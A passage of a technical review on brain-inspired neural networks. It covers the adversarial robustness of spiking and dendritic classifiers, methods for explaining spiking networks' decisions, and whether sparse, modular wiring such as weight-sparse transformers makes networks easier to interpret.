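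Brendel and Bethge restored usable gradients by making the sigmoids less steep, which barely changed the units' outputs. They calculated the attack on this modified copy and applied it to the original network, whose accuracy fell from 96.6% under the naive attack to 1.7%. For a saturated network of ReLUs, they scaled down the final layer instead, and accuracy fell from 98.0% to 8.4%. The method resembles a surrogate gradient. The original error is a clear case of gradient masking.

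Brendel and Bethge didn't have the original code, so they couldn't rule out differences between the two networks, and they retested only the one-step attack. But the original paper also contains evidence against the iterative results. The formulas for those attacks set no limit on how far the image could change, so a successful search could have ended at an ordinary picture of a 7. When Nayebi and Ganguli gradually blended a 3 into a 7, the network's classification switched, so images that it classified as a 7 clearly existed. The search had still failed to find one after 30 million steps.

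One part of the 2017 proposal doesn't depend on gradients. Nayebi and Ganguli observed that their networks had a few large weights and many tiny ones, as the brain's synapses do. For a simple linear classifier that separates two classes with prototypes w₁ and w₂ at right angles to each other, the smallest budget that can turn the first prototype into an error is

ε_min = ‖w₁‖² / ‖w₂ − w₁‖₁

The denominator is the sum of the absolute weights, which, for a fixed Euclidean length, is smaller when a few weights dominate. For example, if a weight vector of length 1 has 10,000 entries that all equal 0.01, the sum is 100, but if one entry is 1 and the rest are zero, the sum is 1. An attacker who can change every pixel slightly has far less influence in the second case. However, the classifier then depends on fewer pixels, which helps an attacker who can change those pixels a lot.

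### Networks with realistic dendrites

By 2026, researchers could train networks of simulated neurons with branches. In *Going deeper with morphologically detailed neural networks by simulation-based gradient propagation*, He, Du and Huang (2026) gave their units the shape of a pyramidal neuron from a mouse brain, divided into many electrically connected compartments. An input on a distant branch weakens on its way to the cell body. The network turns each pixel into a regular train of spikes and simulates half a second of activity per image.

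For training, a second set of simple neurons carries the errors backwards, and their voltages represent the gradients. These neurons need exact copies of the forward weights, so the method runs backpropagation inside the simulation and is not a proposal for how brains learn. Accuracy on clean images was within about 0.3 percentage points of that of comparable conventional networks. The fully connected versions reached 98.4% on MNIST and 52.6% on CIFAR-10.

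He and colleagues then tried transfer attacks, using FGSM images made on a conventional 20-layer ResNet. At ε = 0.2, the fully connected detailed networks were more accurate than their conventional counterparts by 5.22 points on MNIST and 3.56 on CIFAR-10. A detailed convolutional network had an advantage of 0.51 points on MNIST, but its convolutional layers used neurons without dendrites to save time. The fully connected detailed networks were also more accurate at high attack strengths in tests with a second source network and two more attacks, PGD and DeepFool.

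Most of this advantage didn't come from the dendrites. When the team removed the dendritic branches but kept the spike trains and the averaging over time, the networks still beat the conventional ones. At ε = 0.2, the dendrites added between 0.39 and 1.33 points on MNIST, depending on the attack, and between 0.82 and 1.73 on CIFAR-10. They account for about a quarter of the 5.22 points on MNIST.

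The spike code is one likely explanation for part of the rest. A pixel of brightness p, between 0 and 1, sends its first spike after 90 + 50/(p + 0.01) milliseconds. The simulation stops at 500 milliseconds, so a pixel dimmer than about 0.11 never spikes. Brightening a black background pixel to 0.1 therefore has no effect on the network, and brightening it to 0.2 produces only one late spike. An attacker who makes the images on a conventional network does not account for this cut-off.

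The dendrites in this model also lack the property that inspired Nayebi and Ganguli. They are passive, with no switch-like behaviour. He and colleagues show that once the voltages have settled, each layer computes

V_next = W·f(V)

where f is a ReLU and W combines the strength of each synapse with the electrical resistance between it and the cell body. A conventional layer has the same form. Passive branches rescale the weights and affect how the voltages fluctuate, but they don't limit how many inputs a neuron can add up, so the experiment doesn't test the 2017 idea.

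He and colleagues restrict their claim to transfer attacks and recommend white-box tests that include the conversion to spikes. Their results are also hard to compare with others because the attack budget, ε = 0.2, equals 51 brightness steps, more than six times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Larger tests would be slow. The team estimates that training a convolutional version on CIFAR-10 would take four weeks on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU, and that a single pass through ImageNet would take a month.

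## Explaining the decisions of spiking networks

Spiking networks might be easier to explain than conventional ones, even if they are no harder to fool. Researchers have built several methods for explaining the networks' decisions, but the most rigorous method works only on tiny networks, and the methods for larger networks have had mixed results.

### What a record of spikes offers

Spikes give a finite record of every signal the neurons sent. A layer of 16 neurons running for 16 time steps produces 256 yes-or-no values. If the weights are also simple, rules such as "this neuron fires when at least two of its three inputs fire" describe the network exactly, and a computer can analyze those rules with logic.

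Timing makes the decisions of spiking networks harder to explain, because a spike can matter at one moment and not at the next. *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026) tested moving each input event, one at a time, to a neighbouring time bin, and some moves changed the classifier's answer. An explanation that adds up importance over time would hide this effect.

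The record of spikes also leaves out the membrane potential, so it doesn't show whether a silent neuron is at rest or about to fire. When a neuron does fire, part of the cause may be input that arrived many time steps earlier.

Spikes also cause trouble for attribution methods that use gradients. Integrated gradients, a common method for conventional networks, gradually turns a blank input b into the real input x and adds up the gradients along the way:

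attribution of input i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫ ∂F/∂xᵢ ds, with the gradient taken at b + s(x − b) and s running from 0 to 1

With exact gradients, the attributions add up to the total change in the network's output, F, a property known as completeness. Surrogate gradients break this property. Suppose a neuron with a threshold of 1 receives a single input that rises from 0 to 1.5, so its output jumps from 0 to 1. With the arctangent surrogate from earlier and a sharpness of 2, the input's attribution is only 0.72, which leaves 0.28 of the change unexplained.

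*Softmax-Free Attention in Spiking Transformers as Zero-Temperature Two-Level Systems* (2026) measured this error in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, applied to images. When the method scored the network's attention maps, the attributions differed from the change in output by 6.5% with LIF neurons and by about 0.01% without them. When it scored pixels, the median error was 24% for the spiking network and 27% for the non-spiking one, so spikes were not the main source of error in the pixel scores.

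### Heat maps from the gaps between spikes

Kim and Panda (2021), in *Visual explanations from spiking neural networks using inter-spike intervals*, avoided gradients altogether. Their spike activation map is a heat map of the image for each time step, based on the observation that spikes close together are more likely to make the next neuron fire. If a neuron fires at time t, each of its earlier spikes, at time t′, adds

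exp(−γ·|t − t′|)

to the neuron's score. The constant γ sets how quickly old spikes stop counting. A neuron that is silent at time t scores zero. The heat at each position in the image is the sum of the scores of all neurons at that position in the chosen layer.

With γ = 0.5, a neuron that fires at step 10 after spikes at steps 8 and 9 scores 0.37 + 0.61 = 0.98. If the earlier spikes were at steps 2 and 4 instead, it scores 0.07.

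Kim and Panda tested the maps on a VGG11 network trained on Tiny ImageNet. In a picture of a lion, a map from the fourth layer highlighted details such as the eyes and nose, and one from the eighth layer highlighted the whole face. To check the maps, they trained a conventional VGG11 and used Grad-CAM to explain its decisions. Grad-CAM uses gradients to find the image regions that support a given class. They measured the difference between the spiking network's map and the Grad-CAM map at each time step and kept the smallest value. Directly trained spiking networks came closer to Grad-CAM than converted ones, and Kim and Panda concluded that direct training makes spiking networks more interpretable.

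This is weak evidence, because two networks may rely on different parts of the picture even when their heat maps look alike. The spike activation map also does not depend on the class the network predicted or the weights of any later layers. It shows where neurons fire in quick succession, which may not be why the network classified the picture as "lion" instead of "dog".

Kim and Panda also attacked both networks with FGSM at 4/255. The Grad-CAM maps changed a lot, while the spike activation maps hardly changed, and they took this stability as a sign of robustness. But they used a different explanation method for each network, so the method could account for the difference. Where the attack did fool the spiking network, an unchanged map would also have failed to explain the new answer.

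### Testing the maps by deleting spikes

A more direct test is to delete the input spikes that a map scores highest. If the map is right, accuracy should fall faster than when the same number of spikes are deleted at random. Bitar, Rosales and Paulitsch (2023) ran this test in *Gradient-based feature-attribution explainability methods for spiking neural networks* on a small spiking network, using 600 greyscale CIFAR-10 images that the network had classified correctly.

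The spike activation map did worse than random deletion, whichever layer it came from. It beat random deletion when its scores were reversed, so that the "least important" spikes were deleted first. On the DVS-Gesture recordings, however, the original map did better than the reversed one. Bitar and colleagues could not fully explain these results or say which layer to use.

The CIFAR-10 experiment may not have been a fair test of the map. It used time-to-first-spike coding, in which each pixel sends a single spike, whereas Kim and Panda had used Poisson coding and considered CIFAR-10 images too small for useful heat maps. Even so, users can't rely on a map if they don't know in advance whether to reverse it.

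Bitar and colleagues proposed using surrogate gradients to explain a spiking network's decisions. Their simplest method counts the spikes of the winning output neuron and calculates how that count would change if a spike appeared or disappeared at each point of the input. They also adapted integrated gradients to event cameras. A spike can't be dimmed gradually, so their version starts with an empty recording and adds more and more of the real one. On DVS-Gesture, deleting the top-scoring 5% of possible spike positions eliminated the network's support for its original answer, so surrogate gradients can find the spikes that matter even though they are inexact.

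When the team deleted pixels instead of spikes, LIME and RISE generally did better than the methods designed for spiking networks. Both treat the network as a black box, altering the input and watching the output, so they work on any classifier. They are also slow. LIME takes about 50 seconds per map and RISE about 13, compared with 0.03 seconds for the simplest gradient method.

The explanations also depended heavily on the spike code. With time-to-first-spike coding, the maps had clear clusters, but with Poisson coding they were noisy and didn't seem to focus on the object. The difference may come from what the networks learned, or only from the difficulty of turning scores for thousands of spikes into scores for pixels.

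### Treating silence as evidence

A neuron's silence can also affect a decision. Nguyen, Nauta and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Attribution Explanations for Spiking Neural Networks*, took this into account in a method called temporal spike attribution, which also uses the network's weights. It starts by giving each neuron a score at time t:

N(t) = Σ over t′ ≤ t of { exp(−γ(t − t′)) if the neuron fired at t′; −(1/B)·exp(−γ(t − t′)) if it did not }

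Here γ matches the neuron's leak, and B is the size of the preceding layer, which limits the effect of a single absent spike. The method then multiplies each neuron's score by the weights of its outgoing connections. It multiplies the results layer by layer to link every input to every output class, then multiplies by the network's probability for each class to get the attribution.

For example, suppose B is 10 and a neuron has a weight of −0.5 to the output for "breakfast". A spike at the current step contributes 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5, which counts against breakfast. Silence contributes −0.1 × (−0.5) = +0.05, which counts slightly in its favour.

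Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In the first, an artificial task, two signals were each on or off and each of the four combinations was a class, so inactivity mattered as much as activity. The networks were 93% to 98% accurate. In the second, networks had to recognise activities such as sleeping or eating breakfast from on-off sensors in two people's homes. Their accuracy was 50% to 52% when every activity counted equally, compared with 9% for always guessing the most common one.

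To measure correctness, the team flipped the highest-scoring stretches of the input one after another, turning "on" into "off" and vice versa. They recorded accuracy as the changes accumulated and calculated the area under the curve. A smaller area means that accuracy fell faster, so the method had found more important stretches.

| Task and network | Spike activation map | Temporal spike attribution, spikes only | Temporal spike attribution, with silences |
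|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 1 layer | 0.628 | 0.404 | 0.115 |
| Artificial, 2 layers | 0.762 | 0.809 | 0.426 |
| Artificial, 3 layers | 0.822 | 0.813 | 0.520 |
| Household, 1 layer | 0.329 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| Household, 2 layers | 0.655 | 0.633 | 0.170 |
| Household, 3 layers | 0.377 | 0.505 | 0.154 |

Including silences helped in every case. Adding the weights without the silences gave a clear benefit only in the one-layer networks, which seem to have had no hidden neurons. In deeper networks, multiplying scores through the layers makes them shrink, and positive and negative contributions can cancel out. This is a serious limit, because three layers is very few by current standards.

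The team's other measures are less convincing. To test whether an explanation was complete, they shuffled every part of the input with a score of exactly zero and checked whether the answer stayed the same. With the version that includes silences, it did in 96% to 100% of cases, but that version also gives scores to silent stretches, so there was probably little left to shuffle. To measure compactness, they added up the sizes of all the scores, which makes any explanation look compact if the weights are small. Nguyen and colleagues say the method isn't ready for use, partly because they had not tested whether people understand its explanations.

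### Turning a network into logic

The logical method of Kar and colleagues gives a guarantee that no heat map offers. Each weight in their networks is 0 or 1, or in some versions −1, 0 or 1. The neurons don't leak, and they reset to zero after each spike. For every neuron X and time step t, the method creates a statement that is true if X fires at t. It then links the statements with rules of the form

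X fires at t if and only if (potential left from t − 1) + (weighted sum of input spikes at t) ≥ threshold

The resulting binary causal model reproduces the network exactly. In this method, an explanation is a set of pixel values from the image that guarantees the network's output, whatever the other pixels are. The set must also be minimal, so that no smaller subset of it guarantees the same output.

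A network of three neurons shows how this works. Neuron H₁ receives pixels a and b and has a threshold of 2. Neuron H₂ receives pixel c and has a threshold of 1. The output neuron O receives H₁ and H₂ and also has a threshold of 1. Pixel d connects to nothing. In a single time step, the rules are

H₁ = a AND b

H₂ = c

O = H₁ OR H₂

Suppose all four pixels are on, so O fires. The algorithm starts with the full list and tries to remove one pixel at a time, using a logic solver to check whether the remaining pixels still force O to fire. It can remove a and then b, because c alone is enough. It can't remove c, because O might not fire without it. It can remove d, so the explanation is "c is on". If the algorithm had tried c first, it would have ended with "a and b are on". Both explanations are correct, but the method returns only one.

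Neurons' memory of earlier steps makes their outputs harder to explain. Suppose that only a is on at step 1 and only b at step 2. H₁ keeps a potential of 1 after the first step, reaches 2 at the second and fires. Kar and colleagues explain the output at a given step using only the pixels at that step, so their explanation could mention b but not the earlier spike from a, which H₁ also needed to fire.

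### Solving times on MNIST

Kar and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST. Networks with weights of 0 or 1 classified the digits 1, 5 and 9 with 92% to 95% accuracy, and networks with weights of −1, 0 or 1 classified all ten digits with 85% to 92% accuracy.

The type of solver made a large difference to the running time. A SAT solver works only with true-or-false statements, so each neuron's rule has to list the combinations of inputs that reach the threshold. A neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50 has about 10²⁹ combinations of exactly 50 inputs. An SMT solver can also add whole numbers, so the same rule needs one sum and one comparison. On the three-digit networks, the SAT version took 6 to 11 hours per explanation. The table gives the times for the SMT version.

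| Task | Hidden neurons | Mean search time | Pixels in the explanation, out of 784 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three digits | 8 | 3 minutes | 98 |
| Three digits | 16 | 8 minutes | 214 |
| Three digits | 32 | 8 minutes | 164 |
| Ten digits | 32 | 60 minutes | 280 |
| Ten digits | 64 | 47 minutes | 432 |
| Ten digits | 128 | 16 minutes | 437 |

An explanation that lists 437 pixels, more than half the image, is of little use to a person. The lists are long partly because the guarantee has to hold for all possible values of the remaining pixels, including those that make the image look nothing like a digit. The search needs only about one solver query per pixel, but the worst-case time per query grows exponentially with problem size. The method leaves out leak and spike-timing codes, and with them much of what distinguishes spiking networks, because they would have made the problem harder.

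Kar and colleagues compared their explanations with SHAP, which scores each pixel by sampling many altered inputs. On average, 47% of the pixels that SHAP marked as relevant had no connection to the hidden layer and so could not have affected the answer. This figure fell from 57% with 10,000 samples to 37% with a million. Their method can't make this mistake, because its removal step discards every pixel without a connection.

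The comparison is slightly unfair to SHAP. SHAP is based on Shapley values, which are zero for any input that never affects the output, so these errors come from limited sampling and the team's cut-off for relevance. Checking the weights would also immediately remove the unconnected pixels. The logical method's stronger advantage is that its list is provably sufficient and contains nothing redundant.

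Kar and colleagues cite earlier work that computed the same kind of explanation for binary networks without spikes, and even for small networks with real-valued weights, so this advantage doesn't come from spikes. Binary values simplify the logic, but adding time steps complicates it again.

### Groups of neurons that fire together

Tracing a decision through individual spikes would be less informative if the network relied on groups of neurons. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) looked for such groups in an 18-layer SEW-ResNet that classified 72% of CIFAR-100 images correctly. For each neuron, the researchers found the neurons in the previous layer that fired at the same time steps as that neuron more often than chance would predict. To estimate the chance level, they shifted the spike records in time 150 times. They kept positive correlations more than four standard deviations above the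 average for the shifted records.

They then measured how often a neuron fired depending on how many members of its group fired together. Many neurons stayed almost silent until that number passed a threshold, after which their firing rate rose steadily, giving a curve like that of a ReLU. On average, the rise began when about 16% of the group fired at once, which happened in only about 8% of cases. In the last layers, strong group activity was also associated with images of the neuron's preferred class. The same team had earlier seen a similar pattern in the visual cortex of mice.

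The researchers used several checks to find out whether the groups matter:

- They compared each group with a control group of the same size, made up of neurons that had no significant correlation with the target neuron.
- They checked that the response curves stayed the same across four batches of test images.
- They shuffled the trained weights within each layer, after which the typical response curves disappeared and the deeper layers no longer formed coherent groups.
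- They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a neuron would fire, using either the number of active group members or the full record of which ones were active. Knowing which ones were active improved the predictions only slightly.

The control groups are a weak test. The researchers chose the members of the real groups because they fired together with the target, so those members were bound to predict it better than the controls did. The four batches were not independent, because the researchers used the whole test set to define the groups. Shuffling the weights silenced most of the neurons, which shows that the pattern depends on training but not that the groups do the computing. The ReLU-like curve fitted poorly for 5,946 of the roughly 8,000 neurons sampled in one middle layer.

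The result on neuron identity matters most for explanation. If the number of active neurons predicts the next neuron's firing almost as well as their identities do, a single spike explains little about why that neuron fired. A full causal trace would then contain many interchangeable spikes. Single neurons may also respond to several unrelated things, which would make them even harder to interpret. But *Rare Events, Real Signals* reports only correlations, and many neurons in a group have no direct connection to the target neuron. To show that a group causes a decision, researchers would have to silence or activate it and watch the output, which the paper leaves to future work.

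### The missing comparison with conventional networks

No published study seems to have shown that a spiking network is easier to explain than a matched conventional one. Kim and Panda claim an advantage for spiking networks, but an earlier version of their paper, *Visual Explanations from Spiking Neural Networks using Interspike Intervals* (2021), states that their map can't be applied to conventional networks, which rules out using it for a direct comparison. Nguyen, Bitar and Kar each compared explanation methods on spiking networks only.

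*Softmax-Free Attention in Spiking Transformers as Zero-Temperature Two-Level Systems* applies the same attribution methods and tests to a spiking and a non-spiking transformer, mainly to rank the methods. The rankings are largely similar for the two networks. In both, the top-ranked method depended on how the test removed parts of the image. Shapley sampling, a relative of SHAP, came first whenever it removed patches the same way the test did. When it used blurred or grey patches and the test used black ones, it fell to between fifth and eighth place.

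Even the explanations changed with this choice. Shapley maps made with black patches and with blurred patches had a rank correlation of only 0.31, although they explained the same decisions of the same network. A fair comparison between spiking and conventional networks would therefore need several ways of removing parts of the input, and networks with similar architecture and accuracy. It would also need to test whether people can use the explanations to predict what each network will do.

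## Whether sparse, modular structure makes networks easier to understand

Some designers copy the brain's organisation rather than its spikes. The brain's wiring is sparse, most of its connections are short, and groups of neurons specialise. A network built this way might have fewer parts to examine, each with a clearer function. Researchers have tried this with car steering, small mathematical problems and language. But the clearest circuits so far come from a language model whose designers removed most of its connections without imitating a brain.

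### More features than neurons

In mechanistic interpretability, a feature is a property that a network represents internally, such as the presence of a curve in part of an image. A circuit is a set of features, linked by weights, that performs a task. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, explain that each feature would ideally have its own neuron. Real networks have too few neurons for this, so many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

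The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores features as overlapping patterns across its neurons. Two neurons can store three features, for example, if each feature has its own combination of values:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a feature, a later layer multiplies the two neurons' values by that feature's pattern and adds the results. If only A is present, the readings for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, leaving only A. If A and B occur together, each reads only 0.5. Superposition therefore works well when features rarely occur together. It lets the network represent three features with two neurons, but the first neuron's value depends on all three features, so it is hard to interpret by itself.

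Sparse activity and sparse wiring may each make a network easier to understand. With sparse activity, few neurons are active on any one input, so a person has fewer to check when explaining a single decision. But a neuron that is active on only 1% of inputs can still respond to two unrelated things, and it may connect to thousands of other neurons.

Sparse wiring limits those connections. If a neuron has only five inputs, a person can trace it back through the same five weights whatever the network is processing. Sparse wiring also discourages superposition, which uses more of the limited connections. To read a feature, a later neuron needs a connection to every neuron that helps store it, so reading feature B above takes two. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for language models. It also reports that sparser wiring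 led to sparser activity without anything else encouraging it.

### A car steered by 19 neurons

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) steered a car with a control circuit inspired by the worm *C. elegans* in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*. The worm's nervous system lacks close to 90% of the connections it could have, according to *Brain-Inspired Deep Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021). In the car's controller, signals pass from 32 inputs to 12 interneurons, then to 6 command neurons and finally to 1 motor neuron, with some loops along the way. The controller has 253 synapses.

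The neurons don't spike. For a neuron with one incoming synapse, the standard equation is

dx/dt = −x/τ + f·(A − x)

In this equation, x is the neuron's state, τ is the time constant of its decay without input, f is the strength of the incoming signal, and A is the value towards which that signal pulls the state. The effective time constant is τ/(1 + τf). If τ is one second, the effective time constant is one second with no input and 0.2 seconds when f is 4 per second. Stronger input therefore makes the neuron react faster. Engineers call such neurons "liquid" because their time constants vary.

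The team tested the controller on a real car. An LSTM, a conventional network with memory, did better than the controller on recorded driving but drove poorly when the researchers introduced disturbances. In IST Austria's *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), Hasani says that the new system concentrated on the kerb and the horizon, and that the team could identify the role of every cell in any driving decision.

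But the 19 neurons do not receive the camera image. A conventional convolutional network first picks out the important parts of the scene and reduces them to the 32 values. The whole system has 75,000 trainable parameters. *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses* (2024) describes a later 19-neuron controller with 444 synapses and 1,833 parameters. A controller of that size would account for only 2.4% of the original system's parameters, so nearly all of them are in the vision layers. If those layers misidentify a shadow as the edge of the road, examining the control neurons can show how the car reacted to the error but not why the error happened.

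It is also unclear how much the worm's sparse wiring contributes to interpretability. In *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, Farsang and Grosu (2026) trained 19-neuron steering networks in which every neuron connects to every other. They measured how closely each neuron's activity followed the shape of the road. Three neuron types with synapses modelled on chemical ones, including the type Lechner used, had average correlations of about 0.65 to 0.77, compared with 0.32 to 0.53 for six other types, including LSTMs. Farsang and Grosu cite earlier work in which sparse wiring did help, but the three chemical-synapse types did well here without it.

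The correlation is a doubtful measure of interpretability, though. Farsang and Grosu used the network's own steering output to represent the road, so a network in which all 19 neurons copied the steering angle would get a perfect score. We could easily label such neurons but would learn almost nothing from them about how the network computed the angle. Farsang and Grosu also found that random noise changed heat maps of the camera image least in the networks with the most elaborate neurons. But the method they used, VisualBackprop, builds these maps from the activity of the convolutional layers, so the maps mainly describe the vision part of the network.

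In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) wanted each neuron to represent a different strategy. They trained a decision tree to predict each neuron's activity from the robot's situation, then treated each path through the tree as a strategy. One of their scores measures how much better the best-matching neuron tracks a strategy than the second-best does. On simple control tasks, networks that scored higher on this measure tended to have shorter, simpler explanations (rank correlation 0.43 to 0.51). A modularity score, which measures whether each neuron tracks only one strategy, had little correlation with how short and simple the explanations were (−0.11 to 0.16). The team warns that entangled neurons can prevent interpretation even in very small networks.

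### Charging connections for their length

In a brain, a long connection takes up space, uses energy and delays signals. An ordinary artificial network has no such cost, and its neurons have no positions. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced brain-inspired modular training, which gives each neuron a position and charges every connection for its length:

total loss = prediction loss + λ·Σ d·|w|

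d = A·|x − x′| + y₀

The sum covers all connections, where w is a connection's weight, x and x′ are the sideways positions of the neurons it joins, and y₀ is the distance between layers. With A = 2 and y₀ = 0.1, a connection straight up to the next layer adds 0.1 to the penalty per unit of weight, while one that crosses the full width of the network adds 2.1. The penalty therefore removes weak connections and favours short ones. The method applies a similar penalty to the neurons' bias terms.

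Gradient descent can leave two closely linked neurons at opposite ends of their layers, so every 200 steps the algorithm tries swapping important neurons with others in the same layer and keeps the swaps that shorten the connections. Each neuron takes its weights with it, so a swap doesn't change what the network computes. Some of the improvement is therefore in how the network is drawn, although the new positions do affect later training.

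In one test, a network had to learn two formulas at once:

y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄)

y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³

After training on two formulas that share no inputs, the network had split into two parts, one for each formula. Its error rose from 0.0058 to 0.0074. On a harder formula with nested steps, the error rose about elevenfold but stayed small. Accuracy on the MNIST digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%.

Seeing a network's modules did not always explain how they worked. Liu and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. It formed three visible modules, and removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. They compare the modules to voters in a majority vote, but if each module could find the answer by itself, the remaining two would still get it right. The modules must depend on each other in some way that the drawing of the network doesn't show.

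Features could also stay spread across neurons. In a small transformer trained to work out the slope of a line from an example, several neurons correlated with the slope, but none determined it alone. Pairs of neurons encoded it nonlinearly.

The structure was also sensitive to small random changes in the starting weights. In the modular-addition network, adding noise with a standard deviation of one millionth noticeably changed the connections in the later layers. Every experiment was small enough to run on a laptop processor within two hours, and Liu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method works on larger problems. A drawing of a network with billions of connections would be unreadable even if most of them were short.

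### The Dragon Hatchling

The Dragon Hatchling is a language model from the company Pathway. In *The Dragon Hatchling*, Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025) report that versions with 10 million to 1 billion parameters performed about as well as models of the same size that use the architecture of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. They describe the design in terms of spiking neurons, but the version they trained passes continuous values, which are never negative and are mostly zero.

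The model keeps its memory of the current text in what Kosowski and colleagues call synapses. These differ from the trained weights, which stay fixed while the model reads. The synapses follow Hebbian learning, a rule from neuroscience in which a connection grows stronger when the neurons at its two ends are active in sequence:

change in σ(i, j) = Y(i)·X(j)

If neuron i has an activity of 0.5 and neuron j then has an activity of 0.4, the synapse between them grows by their product, 0.2. If either neuron is silent, the synapse doesn't change. When activity is sparse, each word therefore changes few synapses, and a synapse might come to represent a single concept.

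To look for such synapses, the team used an eight-layer model trained on European Parliament translations. The practical version of the model stores its memory in compressed form, so the researchers first reconstructed the individual synapses in one part of the fifth layer. They then searched for synapses that distinguished sentences that mention a concept from those that don't, and found a few that responded to currencies or country names. One currency synapse responded to both "British Pound" and the French "livre sterling".

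The team tested the currency synapse on 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that didn't mention currencies, all written by ChatGPT. The synapse scored higher on the currency sentence in about 95% of the 2,500 possible pairs. Because the sentences were new, the search is unlikely to have found a coincidence. But a synapse that responded to economics in general, or to amounts of money, might also have passed, because the test compared currency sentences only with political ones.

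It's also hard to tell how typical these synapses are. Kosowski and colleagues give examples instead of a rate, and don't report running the same search on an ordinary transformer. A network they analysed elsewhere in the paper has 8,192 neurons, and a full set of synapses between that many neurons has 67 million entries. A search of that many might find a few selective synapses even if most had mixed meanings. The team also didn't change the currency synapse to test whether the model's translations depended on it.

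Their other evidence is about how sparse the activity is. They trained a model with 65,536 neurons on strings in which a random eight-letter word appeared eight times in a row. Neurons in the higher layers were active when the word was new and became less active as it repeated. This suggests that these neurons are active mainly when the input is surprising, but a neuron that is rarely active can still be polysemantic.

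### Removing connections without copying a brain

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also mildly restricted activations, allowing about one in four to be nonzero.

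To find the circuit for a task, the researchers froze as many neurons and channels as they could at their average values while keeping the model good at the task. Each part is either kept or frozen, an all-or-nothing choice like a spike, so they used a surrogate gradient to learn which parts to keep. Across 20 simple tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same general ability. Freezing only the parts in the circuit severely damaged performance, which is evidence that the model needed them.

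One circuit, with only 12 nodes and 9 connections, closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Early in the model, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, while another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where that output determines the closing mark.

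Gao and colleagues used a second circuit to make a successful prediction about new inputs. The circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 symbols but only 0.05 over 40, which is less than the 0.1 produced by one open bracket over 10. The researchers therefore expected the model to make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. None of the brain-inspired designs above has produced a comparable prediction from its internal structure.

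These circuits were among the easiest to understand. The researchers chose three tasks that looked simple and spent about a day on each. The parts they described in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts they left out add another 1,217, so the circuit would be hard to find without knowing the task in advance. Some neurons still represented several concepts, especially in circuits for harder tasks.

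Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined individual weights without choosing a task first. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then proposed rules for when the weight mattered, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To test a rule f, they put the weight back only where the rule applied and calculated

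recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L_removed − L₀)

L₀ is the loss of the intact model, L_removed is the loss without the weight, and L_f is the loss with the weight restored only where the rule applies. For a rule to count as good, restoring the weight where it applied had to undo at least 75% of the increase in loss caused by removing the weight. Restoring the weight everywhere else could undo at most 25%, and the rule could apply to at most half of the text.

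On ten fresh samples of text, 15% of the nonzero weights in the OpenAI model had a rule that reliably passed. The fairest comparison is between two models that another researcher, Drori, trained on the same simple stories with the same architecture. In the sparse model 9.6% of the weights had a rule that passed, compared with 1.5% in the dense one. Sparse wiring therefore seems to make single weights easier to describe, though most still had no rule that passed. The rates varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, but the ranking of the tested models stayed the same. The rules explain when a weight matters but not what it does.

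Sparse autoencoders offer a way to study a model without retraining it. An autoencoder takes the activity a of one layer and tries to rebuild it from a small selection of features in a large dictionary:

minimise ‖a − D·h‖² + λ·Σ hᵢ, with every hᵢ ≥ 0

Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and h lists how active each feature is. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most entries of h at zero. The dictionary can hold millions of features, far more than the layer has neurons, so features that share neurons can have separate columns. Neuroscientists studied sparse codes in vision long before this method existed, but the method doesn't depend on resembling the brain.

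### Size, cost and scale

| Design | Scale | Readable parts reported | Cost in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural circuit policy | 75,000 parameters | 19 control neurons with 253 synapses | Behind an LSTM on recorded driving, ahead under disturbance |
| Brain-inspired modular training | Toy problems and MNIST | Modules visible in a drawing | 0.5 points on MNIST, up to about 11 times the error on formulas |
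| Dragon Hatchling | 10 million to 1 billion parameters | A few synapses for currencies and countries | Little or none against GPT-2-style models of equal size |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | Circuits with as few as 4 to 9 connections | 100 to 1,000 times the computation for equal ability |
| Sparse autoencoder | Production language models | Features, and circuits that can have hundreds of thousands of connections | None, as the model itself is unchanged |

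Of the readable parts in the table, the worm-inspired circuit is a whole controller, while each OpenAI circuit covers one small task in a model that does many others. The Dragon Hatchling has the best combination of scale and performance among the brain-inspired designs, but the weakest evidence that a person could follow its computations.

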